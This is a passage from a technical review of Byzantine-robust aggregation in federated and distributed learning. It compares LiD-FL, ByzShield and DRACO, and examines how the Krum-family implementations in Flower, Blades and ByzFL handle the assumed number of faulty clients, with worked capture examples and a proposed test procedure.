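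The full version of *LiD-FL* (2024) gives results for a simple classifier on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with three shares of faulty clients. The experiments used 35 clients, all with data from the same distribution, and compared LiD-FL with plain averaging, the median, the geometric median and a limit on the length of each update. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across six attacks.

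| Faulty clients | LiD-FL | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57 | 24 |
| 60% | 55 | 2 |
| 80% | 49 | 1 |

When 60 per cent of clients were faulty, LiD-FL's lowest accuracy with a neural network was 71 per cent on FEMNIST and 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. The other methods fell to 9 per cent or less.

LiD-FL's lowest score in each row of the table came against random Gaussian updates, where plain averaging did better. With 80 per cent of clients faulty, averaging scored 57 per cent against this attack. Random errors of ordinary size largely cancel in an average, but LiD-FL uses only one client's update at a time, so it doesn't get this benefit.

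The final list doesn't show which model is good. Liu and colleagues suggest that each client test the models on its own data and use one it considers acceptable. This works for clients that need a model for themselves, but an operator who needs a single model to publish can't choose it by vote when most voters are faulty. The reported accuracies are for the best model on each list, measured on all the clients' test data, so they apply only if that model is chosen. A model with a backdoor may also pass a client's test, because ordinary data don't contain the trigger.

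LiD-FL also has a threshold, because the operator must set the list size k from an assumed minimum share of honest clients. A list of two tolerates 23 faulty clients out of 35. With 24, the faulty clients can give 12 votes to each of two bad candidates, and the server removes the good one, which has only 11.

LiD-FL's convergence theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and clients with the same data distribution, and it requires many clients. Its lower bound on the probability of success is negative for 35 clients, 60 per cent of them faulty, over the 1,500 rounds of the FEMNIST experiments, so it guarantees nothing in that case. The proof also omits a square in its probability bound, and correcting this raises the number of clients required in that case at least sixfold. The main evidence for LiD-FL is therefore experimental.

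### Repeating the same computation

A server that holds the training data can give the same batch to several workers. Honest workers then return exactly the same gradient, so the server can look for matches. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) takes the most frequent gradient for each batch and then combines these gradients with the coordinate-wise median.

Suppose three workers process the same batch, whose gradient is 5, and the server uses the value that most of them send. If one worker is faulty and sends 100, the server still uses 5. If two are faulty and both send 100, the server uses 100, even if every other worker in the system is honest.

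The way the server distributes the copies determines how many batches the faulty workers can corrupt. Suppose six workers process four batches, A to D, with three copies of each. If three workers receive A and B while the other three receive C and D, two faulty workers in the same group can corrupt half the batches. If each worker instead receives a different pair, any two share at most one batch, so two faulty workers can corrupt only one. Three faulty workers with the pairs AB, AC and BC can still corrupt three of the four.

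ByzShield spreads copies on the same principle. In the paper's simulations, it reduced the share of corrupted gradients by an average of 36 per cent compared with the best earlier method. In training on CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by an average of 20 per cent under the strongest attacks.

DRACO, a system from 2018, is designed to recover exactly the gradient that training without faults would produce. According to Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, this requires at least 2f + 1 copies of every batch to tolerate f faulty workers. With nine faulty workers out of 20, DRACO needs 19 copies, so each worker processes nearly all the data. With ten, it would need 21 copies on 20 workers, which is impossible.

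ByzShield also assumes that fewer than half the workers are faulty. Spreading the copies differently can't remove this limit. If half the workers are faulty and every worker has the same workload, the faulty workers hold half of all the copies, and therefore at least half the copies of some batch.

However, voting can still work when most workers are faulty, if their faults are unrelated. If two honest and three faulty workers process a batch and the faulty answers all differ, the honest workers' matching answer gets the most votes. The server could also recompute a disputed batch itself. This would give the right answer however many workers are faulty, but it would rely on the server's own trusted data and computation instead of the vote.

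### Costs in data, computation and privacy

| Method | Coordinated faulty majority | What the operator must know | Data at the server | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | tolerates | upper limit on faulty workers | a few representative examples per round | loss tests at the server |
| FLTrust | tolerates in tests, with limits | no number of faults | about 100 representative examples | one extra training run per round |
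| LiD-FL | tolerates | lower limit on the honest share | none | every client tests every candidate |
| DRACO, ByzShield | fails | upper limit on faulty workers | the whole training set | several copies of every gradient |

Using trusted data adds little computation. For 20 workers and four trusted examples, Xie and colleagues estimate that Zeno needs 84 operations, each about the size of one pass through the model's parameters, while Krum needs 190 to compare all pairs of vectors. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's test, FLTrust took 6.4 per cent longer than plain averaging.

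LiD-FL uses computation much less efficiently, because only one client trains in each round. With 60 per cent of clients faulty and two models on the list, the chance that an honest client trains the best model is 0.4/2, or 20 per cent. With 80 per cent faulty and five models, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Every client must also download and test each new candidate.

In return, LiD-FL leaves all data with the clients, which may matter most to hospitals and other organisations that can't share records. Cao and colleagues suggest that employees could create a small root dataset, as Google's employees have done by typing on its phone keyboard. Creating one is harder when clients' data differ widely. Molodtsov and colleagues object that keeping representative samples from every client on the server would defeat federated learning's purpose of protecting privacy. DRACO and ByzShield require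 still more access to data because several workers must process the same examples. They therefore suit a data centre whose operator already owns all the training data.

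## Benchmarks, library code and deployments: how tolerance is tested and enforced

Many published experiments give the server the exact number of faulty workers, so they can't show what happens when an operator guesses wrong. In software libraries, the user has to choose this number. In Flower's version of Krum, it defaults to zero, and the rule runs even when too few clients have replied to tolerate the number set. The version in Blades, a benchmark suite, stops with an error if there are too few workers, but its scores raise distances to the fourth power instead of squaring them.

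### Experiments that give the server the true number

Experimenters create the faulty workers themselves, so they can easily give the server the exact number. ByzFL, a Python library for testing robust federated learning, does this in its introductory example, where three honest clients and one faulty client train on MNIST. The program passes one variable, the number of faulty clients, to the attack, to the server's trimmed mean and to nearest-neighbour mixing. Changing this variable changes f and f̂ together, so it cannot create a mismatch between them.

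Reviewers raised this problem when Krum first appeared. The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to m = n − f in Blanchard and colleagues' Multi-Krum experiment suggested showing results for other values of m with the same f. The reviewer also noted that 500 rounds with batches of 100 examples cover only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through the training set. A small bias that attackers repeat every round may do little visible harm in so short a run.

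In *ByzFL*, the paper that introduces the library, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) write that most results come from custom implementations with different assumptions, attacks and measures of success, and that researchers often test new defences only in narrow settings.

The experiments described in earlier sections vary just as much. The share of faulty workers ranges from 5 per cent to more than half, the attacks range from random noise to vectors optimised against the rule, and the honest workers hold anything from identical data to images of a single digit. Only Chen and colleagues varied f̂ over its whole range while keeping f fixed, and they tested the trimmed mean.

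### What a survived attack proves

A claim that a rule tolerates three faulty workers out of 20 covers every set of vectors that those three could send. A single set that breaks the promised bound refutes the claim, so passing tests on a thousand other sets doesn't prove it. In 2017 tests, Krum rejected reversed gradients, but all of them were large. Two years later, Xie and colleagues made Krum fail with small reversed gradients.

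Repeating one attack with new random seeds only tests how often training fails under that attack. If training succeeds in all of five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, because a method that fails that often passes five runs in a row about one time in 20. After three successful runs, the failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent.

A failed run refutes a claim only if the run meets the claim's conditions. The 2017 theorem, for example, requires the gradient to be large compared with the noise, which may not hold when a model stalls near a minimum. Testers also need a fault-free run for comparison, because Krum can perform badly on heterogeneous data even when nobody attacks.

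Bounds on the error of a single round are easier to test because they involve no training. As Bareilles and colleagues point out, the ratio of squared error to honest spread for any one input is a lower bound on κ*, while an upper bound requires a proof that covers all inputs. For Krum* with seven workers, two of them faulty, κ* lies between 1.5 and 9.7. If a computer search found an input with a ratio of 3, the lower bound would rise to 3, but no number of unsuccessful searches would reduce the upper bound.

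Bareilles and colleagues constructed their worst inputs by hand and did not search for others numerically. Their numerical work evaluates their own formulas. They plot the bounds for 100 workers, ten of them faulty, and use bisection to find the value of m at which the upper bound for Multi-Krum starts to fall. For these numbers, the formula gives m = 39. An operator can use this to compare settings under the proved bound, but not to find attacks worse than the known ones.

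### What ByzFL varies

A ByzFL benchmark runs from a single configuration file. In the sample file that González and colleagues print, ten honest clients train on MNIST alongside one to four faulty ones, so the faulty share ranges from 9 to 29 per cent. The file also specifies three levels of heterogeneity, two attacks, two aggregation rules (the median and the trimmed mean) and three random seeds, for a total of 144 training runs. It has an entry for the number of faulty clients but no separate one for f̂.

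For each number of faulty clients and each level of heterogeneity, ByzFL records the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack, then reports the lowest. If a rule reaches 90 per cent under one attack and 40 per cent under another, ByzFL reports 40 per cent. This prevents a rule from looking good because of one favourable attack.

Using the highest accuracy during training can hide a collapse, though, because a model that reaches 90 per cent and then falls to 10 still counts as 90. Accuracy can also vary a lot without collapsing. In ByzFL's introductory example, it fell from 93.2 per cent at step 300 to 85.9 per cent at step 400, then rose to 95.4 per cent at step 500.

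ByzFL also includes a limited numerical search for damaging inputs. Two attacks, the small shift in every parameter and the reversed gradient, each have one adjustable number that sets the size of the shift or reversed vector. For each set of honest vectors, the library tries a range of values and keeps the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean. That value does the most damage as measured by distance in a single round, but another attack may be more damaging over a whole training run, because a smaller error that always points the same way can do more harm.

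The ByzFL code that creates faulty clients raises an error unless they are fewer than the honest ones, so it can't produce a tie or a faulty majority. It also computes only one faulty vector and returns f identical copies of it.

This second limit matters for Krum because a minority of identical vectors can't capture it when n is at least 2f̂ + 3. With n = 20 and f̂ = 3, six faulty workers can capture Krum by sending far vectors and a partner at the average. But if a researcher uses this code to raise the number of faulty workers from three to nine, Krum's error stays bounded throughout, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that Krum withstands capture by nine. ByzFL's rules accept ordinary arrays of numbers, so a researcher can test the far-vector attack by writing out the vectors directly.

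### A test that would locate the limit

A test of Krum's limit has to vary f and f̂ separately and raise f above both f̂ and n/2. It also needs some faulty workers that fail independently and others that coordinate by sending different vectors. The following procedure would do this with n = 20.

1. Give the rule one set of vectors at a time, without training a model. For f̂ = 0, 3, 6 and 8, raise f from 0 to 11.
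2. For each pair, try large independent noise, identical far vectors, and far vectors with one partner at the average. Multiply the faulty vectors by 10, 100 and 1,000. If the error keeps growing in proportion, the faulty workers have captured the rule. If the error levels off, it is bounded.
3. Train models at the values of f on either side of each change, and add the small shift and the slightly reversed gradient, which do their damage without capture.
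4. In every training round, record which worker Krum selected and how far its vector was from the honest mean.
5. Report the worst run for each pair of f and f̂, including its accuracy in the last round and on each class.

The earlier calculations predict what step 2 should show for the original Krum at f̂ = 3, in a model with very many parameters.

| Faulty workers out of 20 | Independent noise | Identical far vectors | Far vectors and a partner at the average |
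|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | bounded error | bounded error | bounded error |
| 6 | bounded error | bounded error | capture |
| 9 | bounded error | bounded error | capture |
| 10 | bounded error | depends on the honest vectors | capture |
| 11 | bounded error | capture | capture |

A benchmark would find no limit here if it used only independent noise, and would put the limit at half the workers if it used only identical vectors. At f̂ = 6, capture in the last column should begin at nine faulty workers instead of six. At f̂ = 8, it should begin at eleven, though ten identical far vectors can capture the rule if the honest vectors differ. If an implementation gives other results, either the code differs from the published rule or the calculation is wrong.

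The training runs in step 3 need more compute. For f̂ = 3, an experimenter could use 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 11 faulty workers. With five attacks and five seeds, that makes 175 runs, plus five without faults. Averaging the five seeds would hide rare failures. If four runs reach 90 per cent accuracy and one reaches only 10, the fifth model is useless, but the average of 74 per cent looks like a moderate loss of accuracy.

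### Krum and Multi-Krum in Flower

Flower's documented default for the number of malicious nodes is 0, and its Multi-Krum selects one update by default. *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum* (Flower Labs, 2025) implements Krum as the same code with m, the number of updates selected, fixed at 1, and the default number of malicious nodes is also 0.

With the default f̂ = 0, Krum still leaves the largest distance out of each score, which offers some protection. When most clients are honest, it takes at least three colluders to get a malicious vector selected. Suppose seven of ten clients are honest and send 0, two colluders send 80, and the third sends 10, the average of seven 0s and one 80. Each honest vector scores 10² + 80² = 6,500. The vector at 10 has a lower score, 7 · 10² + 70² = 5,600, so Krum selects it. With f̂ = 3, the largest value the 2017 proof allows for ten clients,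 the honest vectors score 0 and Krum selects one of them.

A user who sets m to the number of clients loses even this protection, because Multi-Krum then becomes plain averaging.

Flower's selection function doesn't check that n is at least 2f̂ + 3. It scores each vector on its n − f̂ − 2 nearest others, or on one if that number is less than one. Setting f̂ too high therefore produces no error message, but it lets a small group of identical vectors win. With ten clients and f̂ = 8, each score counts only one neighbour, so two colluders can win by sending the same vector.

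Few users would choose such a setting on purpose, but a reasonable one can become too high during training because Flower takes n to be the number of valid replies in the current round, while f̂ stays fixed. Suppose there are 20 clients, eight of them faulty, and f̂ is 8. Each score counts ten neighbours, so eight identical faulty vectors can't win if they are far from the honest ones. If three honest clients lose their connection, 17 replies remain and each score counts only seven neighbours. Each of the eight identical vectors has seven copies, so it scores zero and Krum selects one of them. Honest clients still outnumber faulty ones nine to eight, and setting f̂ to 7 would have prevented this.

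Flower leaves missing replies out instead of counting them as zero, so a silent client can't stop training as it can in the 2017 model.

Users can set the minimum number of clients for each training round, which defaults to two. With two clients and f̂ = 0, each vector's score is its distance to the other, so the scores tie and the model the server keeps depends on the order of the replies. Raising the minimum to 2f̂ + 3 helps, but the minimum applies to the number of clients the server contacts, and some of them may not reply.

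When m is greater than 1, Flower weights the selected updates by the number of training examples each client reports, whereas the proofs for Multi-Krum assume equal weights. Suppose the server selects six updates from honest clients with 500 examples each and one from a faulty client that reports a million. The faulty update receives 99.7 per cent of the weight, so averaging offers almost no protection against it. This weighting doesn't by itself lead to capture, because the faulty update must still be selected, but it removes the main advantage of Multi-Krum over Krum.

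Flower also computes squared distances as ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩, where x and y are whole models rather than changes to a model. This is fast, but it subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. If the models use 32-bit numbers and have squared lengths of about 10,000, rounding can change the result by about 0.001. When the squared distances between honest models are smaller than that, their scores are mostly rounding error.

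Flower does enforce the limit for Bulyan. Its code (Flower Labs, 2025) requires at least 4f̂ + 3 valid replies in each round; otherwise, it logs a warning and returns no new model. With 20 clients and f̂ = 4, it needs 19 replies, so it skips the round if two clients disconnect. The default f̂ is also 0. In Bulyan's first step, the code selects the n − 2f̂ vectors with the lowest scores all at once, whereas the algorithm in the 2018 paper reruns Krum after removing each selected vector.

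The Krum and Multi-Krum code has a 2025 copyright notice but no version number. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan*, from the version 1.23 documentation, already uses the same selection function. PyPI lists version 1.35.0, so a user who relies on these details should check the installed version.

### Krum in Blades

Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum* has no default for f̂, so the user must supply a value. The code raises an error if 2f̂ + 2 is greater than n, so it allows n = 2f̂ + 2, one worker fewer than the 2017 proof requires. However, the error message gives the condition as "greater than or equal to", which would rule this case out.

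Having one worker fewer than Krum's condition n > 2f + 2 requires makes little difference to whether faulty workers can capture the selection. With 20 workers, Blades accepts f̂ = 9, and each score then counts nine neighbours. If nine workers are faulty, each faulty vector has only eight other faulty vectors as possible neighbours. At least one of the nine counted must therefore be honest, so the distance from a selected faulty vector to the honest ones remains bounded.

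The way Blades computes distances causes a bigger change. One function squares the distance between each pair of vectors, and the scoring function squares the result again, so Blades adds up fourth powers, which gives even more weight to the largest distances. Six colluders are still the fewest that can capture Krum at n = 20 and f̂ = 3, but they have more freedom. With fourteen honest workers at 0 and five far vectors at 150, the sixth colluder wins with any value up to about 21 under the original score and up to about 81 under the Blades score. If a server limited the length of every vector, colluders could move the output of the Blades version more than three times as far as that of the original.

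Fourth powers give better protection against identical vectors hidden in the noise. Measured in multiples of the typical honest error, six colluders out of 20 can place such a vector up to about 1.2 from the true gradient instead of 1.5, and nine can place it up to about 1.9 away instead of three. Experiments with this code may therefore make Krum look stronger against the common attacks and weaker against far vectors with a partner. piwheels' *fedlib* (2023) lists a release of the package from 23 November 2023, which may differ from the documented code.

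### A quick way to identify the rule

The documentation for P2PFL, a library for peer-to-peer federated learning, describes a version of Krum that has no setting for f̂ and selects the model with the smallest sum of distances to all the others. Two colluders can capture this rule if the code squares the distances, as in the example with 569 and 100 at the start, but no faulty minority can if the code uses plain distances. The description doesn't mention squaring, so a user has to read the code or test it to find out.

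The seven numbers from that example (3, 4, 5, 7, 12, 100 and 569) are enough for such a test because each rule below gives a different output on them.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Original Krum, f̂ = 2 | 5 |
| Original Krum, f̂ = 0 | 12 |
| Smallest sum of plain distances to all others | 7 |
| Smallest sum of squared distances to all others | 100 |

The second row is what a Flower user gets by leaving f̂ at its default of 0. Each score then has to include one of the two faulty values, and 12 is the honest value closest to 100. Running the same numbers with f̂ = 3 also shows whether a library checks its limit, since 3 is one more than the 2017 proof allows for seven workers. Blades raises an error, while Flower outputs 4. The test doesn't detect the fourth powers in Blades, because Blades outputs 5 at f̂ = 2, as the original does.

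Forgetting to set f̂ can be worse with other rules. ByzFL's *Meamed* averages the n − f̂ values closest to the median of each parameter, and f̂ defaults to 0. With that default, it averages all n values, which is the plain mean and gives no protection.

Calicarpa's *Aggregators* lists the minimum number of workers for each rule, which is 2f̂ + 3 for Krum and 4f̂ + 3 for Bulyan, and mentions that each rule validates its parameters. Calicarpa also provides a function that calculates the largest ratio of honest noise to gradient length covered by the theory of Multi-Krum. An operator can't check this condition by counting workers, but can estimate the noise from repeated batches on a trusted machine to see whether the guarantee still applies late in training.

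The libraries compare as follows.

| Implementation | Default f̂ | Required number of vectors | If there are too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower, Krum and Multi-Krum | 0 | no check against f̂ | computes scores with fewer neighbours |
| Flower, Bulyan | 0 | 4f̂ + 3 | logs a warning and skips the round |
| Blades, Multi-Krum | none, the user must set it | 2f̂ + 2 | raises an error |
| P2PFL, Krum (as documented) | no such setting | no limit that depends on f̂ | not applicable |

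### How many workers are faulty in practice

The right f̂ depends on how often workers fail or come under an attacker's control. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the 2017 paper doubted that a third of the workers would ever be faulty. Krum learned much more slowly than plain averaging when nobody attacked, so the reviewer argued that users would accept it only if they were certain that so many workers would be faulty. The reviewer acknowledged that one third is a standard test case in distributed computing, but thought this was a poor reason to test machine learning the same way.

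The drawback the reviewer describes is real, but the argument sets the required fault rate too high. One very large faulty vector can ruin a plain average. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 machines independently returns a badly wrong vector once in 10,000 rounds on average. Over 10,000 rounds, about 20 would contain a fault, and any of them could destroy a model trained by plain averaging. The chance that two machines ever fail in the same round would be about 2 per cent, and for three it would be about one in 90,000. Even Flower's default of 0 would be enough against such faults, since capture takes at least three faulty workers.

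To replace the illustrative rate with a measured one, an operator needs failure statistics that separate crashes from wrong replies. A crashed machine sends nothing, so a server like Flower's works with fewer replies, which reduces n. Only a machine that keeps replying with wrong numbers counts towards f, so statistics that combine both kinds of failure overstate f. Faults with a common cause, such as a bad software update, need a separate estimate because they can affect most of the machines at once.

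González and colleagues name hardware and software failures, corrupted data and malicious intent as causes of faulty behaviour, but give no rates for them. The one to four faulty clients in their sample file are test values, not an estimate for real systems.

In a deliberate attack, the effort needed to control a given percentage of clients can vary widely between systems. González and colleagues mention hospitals, financial institutions and edge devices such as phones as possible clients. An attacker who controls two of ten hospitals has 20 per cent of the clients. To reach the same share in a system with a million honest phones, an attacker would have to add 250,000 fake ones. How hard it is to add them depends mainly on how the system admits new clients, so an operator who checks each client's identity can justify a lower f̂ than one who lets anyone register.
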